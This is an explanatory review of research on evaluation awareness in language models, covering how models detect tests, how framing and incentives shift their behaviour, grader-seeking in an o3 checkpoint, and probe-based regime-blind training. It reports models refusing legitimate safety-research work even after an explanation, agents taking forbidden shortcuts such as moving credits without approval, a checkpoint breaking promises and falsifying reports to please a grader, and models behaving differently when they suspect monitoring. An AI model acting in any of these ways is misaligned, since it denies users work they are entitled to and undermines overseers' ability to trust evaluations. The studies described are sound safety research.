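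More recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, says the model commented on being tested about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the increase came from the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently. Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found signs that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests.

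Højmark and colleagues cite two later cards. In Claude Opus 4.8, an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

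These percentages do not establish a trend, because they come from different situations and some measure what a model writes while others measure its activations. A model that mentions tests less often may suspect them less often or may just write less about its suspicions.

The UK case study could not show whether suspicion affects sabotage, because human reviewers found no sabotage by any of the four models tested. But Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and some anecdotal evidence suggests that they also do this in real work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for the case study because the research involved deception. In another real task, both models refused to help edit transcripts so that a tested model would think it was in deployment. Sonnet 4.5 agreed after a researcher wrote out the reasons for the work, but Opus 4.5 still refused.

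### From belief to behaviour

To test the next step, researchers can keep a request the same, change only the cue, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, did this with open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Their measure is the "safety validity gap",

$$\mathrm{SVG}(S, c_1, c_2) = |S_{c_1} - S_{c_2}|,$$

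where $S$ is the rate of some safety-relevant behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are two framings of the same request. As a control, they ran harmless prompts with identical wording and found an average gap of only 0.14 percentage points.

They then gave 35 models 200 harmful requests with different framings, three of which are in the table.

| Framing | Average rate of compliance |
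|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

A model that behaves well only in tests should comply less when it is told about a grader, but not when it is told that the situation is real. Here, both statements reduced compliance, and telling the models that the situation was real reduced it slightly more. On average, the extra wording seems to have made the models more cautious, whether it implied evaluation or deployment.

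The average obscures some large differences. Of 140 comparisons between a new framing and the original, 21 were statistically significant, and a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 points in one model, Qwen2-7B. The number of significant differences also depends on how the answers are classified. A language model acting as judge found 21, while a keyword search found only one.

In a separate test of a small DeepSeek model, presenting a task as hypothetical instead of real cut outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. Compliance hardly changed (11.2% and 11.4%), and nearly all the missing refusals became ambiguous answers, so the drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean the model became less safe.

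Nayan and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise evaluations, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Of 37 models, 24 beat chance, and the best reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for humans in earlier research. But much of this ability was sensitivity to format. When the researchers separated the purpose of a request from its format, for instance by rewriting deployment requests in the style of a benchmark, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508. It had apparently learned to recognise the format of benchmarks, which helps identify evaluations only as long as real users write differently.

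The models' activations contained more information than their answers. After the researchers reworded a set of questions about oversight, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) still separated evaluation from deployment questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 or above. The probe might have been using some other difference between the two sets of questions, so its success alone doesn't show that the model represents being tested.

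Nayan and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along the direction that separates evaluation from deployment. Pushing the model towards "deployment" lowered the share of harmful requests that succeeded, and pushing it towards "evaluation" raised it, by up to 7.5 percentage points. Random changes of the same kind had no such effect. This is evidence for the arrow from belief to decision, at least in one small model. The result fits better with an agent that takes less care when it thinks nothing is at stake than with one that hides bad behaviour from evaluators, which one would expect to be safer when pushed towards "evaluation".

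Across the models, recognition, internal representation and behaviour were only weakly related. The researchers compared six measures and found that only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at recognising evaluations tended to be less affected by the framing of harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79). A high recognition score is therefore poor evidence that a model behaves differently in tests.

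### Changing the incentive

None of those framings gave the model anything to gain from an unsafe answer. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) built the incentive into the environment instead. They gave ten models seven office-style tasks on a computer terminal, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, an agent has to stop a cloud service from running out of credits. It can scale down the service and request an extension, or take credits from another team, which requires the finance department's approval.

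Each task had eight variants, and each model attempted every variant three times, giving 210 attempts per variant. The paper states the counts for the baseline and the blocked route, and the other counts follow from the differences and total it reports.

| Variant | Shortcuts taken |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Agent is watched | 6 (2.9%) |
| Policy on the shortcut is vague | 14 (6.7%) |
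| Success is critical | 4 (1.9%) |
| Success is critical, with existential framing | 3 (1.4%) |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The two variants that permit the shortcut give the cleanest test of an incentive, because they differ in whether the shortcut helps to complete the task. The diagram has a path from the decision through the shortcut to completion only in the variant where the shortcut helps. The agents took the shortcut 17 times in that variant and once in the other.

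Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In the example above, scaling down the service still left a shortfall of 500 credits. GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and explained that the finance department could reconcile them later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later transcript review confirmed as shortcuts, the agent tried the official procedure first.

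Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues conclude that the available options matter more than verbal pressure, because emphasising the importance of success had no effect. But an incentive account predicts this result. In the baseline, agents can nearly always complete the task honestly, so raising the value of success does not make the shortcut more attractive. To find out whether stakes matter, the researchers would need to raise them while the official route was blocked.

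The same applies to monitoring the agent. The difference between six shortcuts and four gives no sign that monitoring deters models, but there was hardly any misbehaviour to deter. Adding monitoring to the blocked variant would be a better test.

The response to incentives also varied greatly between models. Two Gemini models took 57 of the 86 shortcuts, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took none. In a follow-up on three tasks with the official route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts. A reminder about the policy cut this to 4 of 18, and so did giving the agent an accepted way to report that it was stuck. The reporting option changes the incentive, because the agent can complete its task without the shortcut, whereas the reminder changes only what the agent has been told. The equal totals therefore don't show why the agents took the shortcut less often, and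 they are rough estimates because each is based on only 18 attempts.

Suspicion of being tested had little visible influence on the agents' behavior. A search of the transcripts found 11 clear mentions of it in 1,680 attempts. The agent did not take the shortcut in ten of these. In the other, a Gemini model considered that it might be in a safety test and took the shortcut anyway.

The UK case study examined a different possible incentive by varying whether the research would change the tested model or another model. An agent that wanted to preserve itself would have more reason to refuse in the first case. Overall refusal rates were about the same in both cases.

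### Whose judgement the utility depends on

Completing a task can please the user, earn a good score from a grader, or be a goal in itself. The results on shortcuts are consistent with a utility node attached to any of these. Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment on o3 to separate the grader from the other parties.

The researchers fine-tuned models on documents to instil beliefs about what the grader wanted, because some models recognised a test when they were told this directly. One model decided to follow the users' preference because graders would reward that, so it looked as if it was serving users when it was trying to please graders.

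Teaching the model one belief at a time didn't work either. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents in which EU law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style. To prevent such inferences, the researchers taught each model that two parties wanted opposite things, and taught a second copy the reverse. A companion article, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), gives their measure as

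$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here $f$ is a behaviour, $G_f$ means that the grader wants it, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other party wants the opposite.

A positive gap suggests attaching the utility node to the grader's verdict, and a negative gap suggests attaching it to the other party's approval. A gap near zero means neither has more influence, as when the model cares only about finishing the task. In the promise-breaking test described earlier, the gap was 78 points for the late checkpoint and 16 for the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

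The late checkpoint broke the promise about as often before it read any of the documents as it did when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The documents changed its behaviour mainly by making it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

The researchers found a similar trend for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Its preferences among the other three parties changed much less. Those preferences would probably have shifted too if later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to what the documents said about any party.

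The researchers also checked the method on models whose goals they had reason to know. After training that taught gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, its average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 to 15. One check partly failed, because a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. The o3 results come from a single training run without safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks, so they don't show how the released o3 behaves.

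The late checkpoint resembles the agent that cares about its score, in the earlier coding example, more than it resembles the agent that cares about quality. But it could also be like the agent that wants to stay in service, because Højmark and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish wanting the grader's approval for its own sake from wanting it as a means to something else, such as release. The distinction matters because, in that example, the agent that wants to stay in service has a reason to write good code in deployment, while the agent that cares about its score does not.

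### Removing the cue

The information bound implies that keeping information about the regime from reaching a model's decision would limit how much its behaviour can differ between regimes. Santos-Grueiro tested one way to do this, regime-blind fine-tuning. During training, a probe predicts the regime from the model's last-layer activations, and the model learns to do its task while making the probe fail. A parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly training penalises information that the probe can use.

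The experiments used stand-ins for evaluation and deployment. Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B learned to behave badly in one of two contexts: to agree with a user who believes the Earth is flat, write insecure code if the date was in a certain year, or reveal a secret in debug mode. Santos-Grueiro then gradually increased $\alpha$.

| Bad behaviour | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the flat-Earth user | Stopped at $\alpha \approx 1$, although the probe had failed from about 0.5 | Stopped near 0.375 while the probe still worked, then returned |
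| Writing insecure code | Never stopped, and the probe kept working | Stopped between about 0.56 and 0.75, then returned |
| Revealing the secret | Stopped at about 0.83, when the probe failed | Stopped, returned and stopped again |

Only the leak in Qwen matched what the theory would suggest, as the behaviour and the detectable information disappeared together. Llama stopped writing insecure code, although the regime remained detectable. (One caption describes the probe as near chance in that range, but the text and summary tables contradict this.) Training may have broken the connection between the cue and the behaviour without removing the information. In the diagram, this would remove an arrow into the decision but leave the arrow from the regime to the cue.

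The reverse happened in the flat-Earth case in Qwen. Over a wide range of $\alpha$, the probe could no longer identify the user's persona, but the model still agreed with the flat-Earth user and gave the correct answer in the companion test. If its answers still depended on the persona, that information must have reached the output in a form the probe could not read. So a failed probe does not establish that a model cannot tell which regime it is in.

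These are small demonstrations, and Santos-Grueiro presents them as diagnostic cases. Each result during the sweep uses one fixed prompt for the bad behaviour and one for normal performance, so a single changed answer moves the measured rate from 100% to 0%. The method also needs training examples labelled by regime. For real tests, developers would have to collect enough genuine deployment data to provide those examples, and a model might still use cues missing from them.

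### Incentive or unfamiliar input

A model may behave differently in a test just because the input is unlike its usual input. Language models are sensitive to wording, order and layout, and a test can differ from real use in all of these. If this explains a gap in behaviour, the gap is a failure to generalise, and the agent has no reason to treat evaluation and deployment differently.

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) asked agents to buy the best product for a user in nine simulated online shops. Each shop had two versions with the same request, products and true prices, but one version used common sales tactics such as sponsored listings and fees that appeared late. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain version and 17.3% in the version with sales tactics. The shop's interests differed from the user's, but the agent's instructions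 did not change and it gained nothing from choosing a worse product.

In a separate trial, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top of the results, and purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. The order in which the request listed two equally important preferences also affected what agents bought. An evaluator who saw changes of this size between a test and deployment could easily mistake them for strategic behavior.

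More reasoning should reduce mistakes but not deliberate responses, so it can sometimes help to tell the two apart. With the sales tactics in place, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. But a failure that persists with more reasoning is not necessarily deliberate. In a shop with over 2,000 products, the same model with a lot of reasoning bought the best product 90% of the time without the tactics and never with them.

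Experiments are more informative when they change the incentive and keep the input as similar as possible. Højmark and colleagues come closest to this. They trained two copies of a model on documents matched for length and style, with only the parties' preferences swapped, and gave both copies the same task. The copies differed by 78 points, which unfamiliar input can't easily explain. The comparison of useful and useless shortcuts is also good evidence, although the environments had to differ somewhat to make the shortcut useless. By contrast, the framing experiments of Nayan and colleagues change the wording and leave the incentive unspecified, so they can show that a model responds but not why.

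These designs show that some models respond to incentives, but not that incentives are the reason models respond to signs of being tested. Showing that would require varying both the cue and the incentive in the same experiment, which none of these experiments does. The second condition for a response incentive implies that an optimal agent has no reason to respond to a cue about the regime if the regime doesn't affect its utility, so any response that remains must have another cause.

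Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes a shortcut in 10% of episodes on a server with a test-like name and 30% on one with a production-like name, when only the test server has a strict monitor. The evaluator then installs the strict monitor on both and makes sure that the agent knows. The rates are now 10% and 18%. The names still make a difference of 8 points, although they no longer say anything useful about the monitor. The part that depends on the incentive is

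$$(30 - 10) - (18 - 10) = 12 \text{ points}.$$

The subtraction assumes that the name's other effects are the same under both monitoring arrangements. It also requires the agent to believe what it is told about the monitor. An announcement in the prompt could look like part of a test, so the evaluator might have to train the agent to hold this belief, as Højmark and colleagues did.
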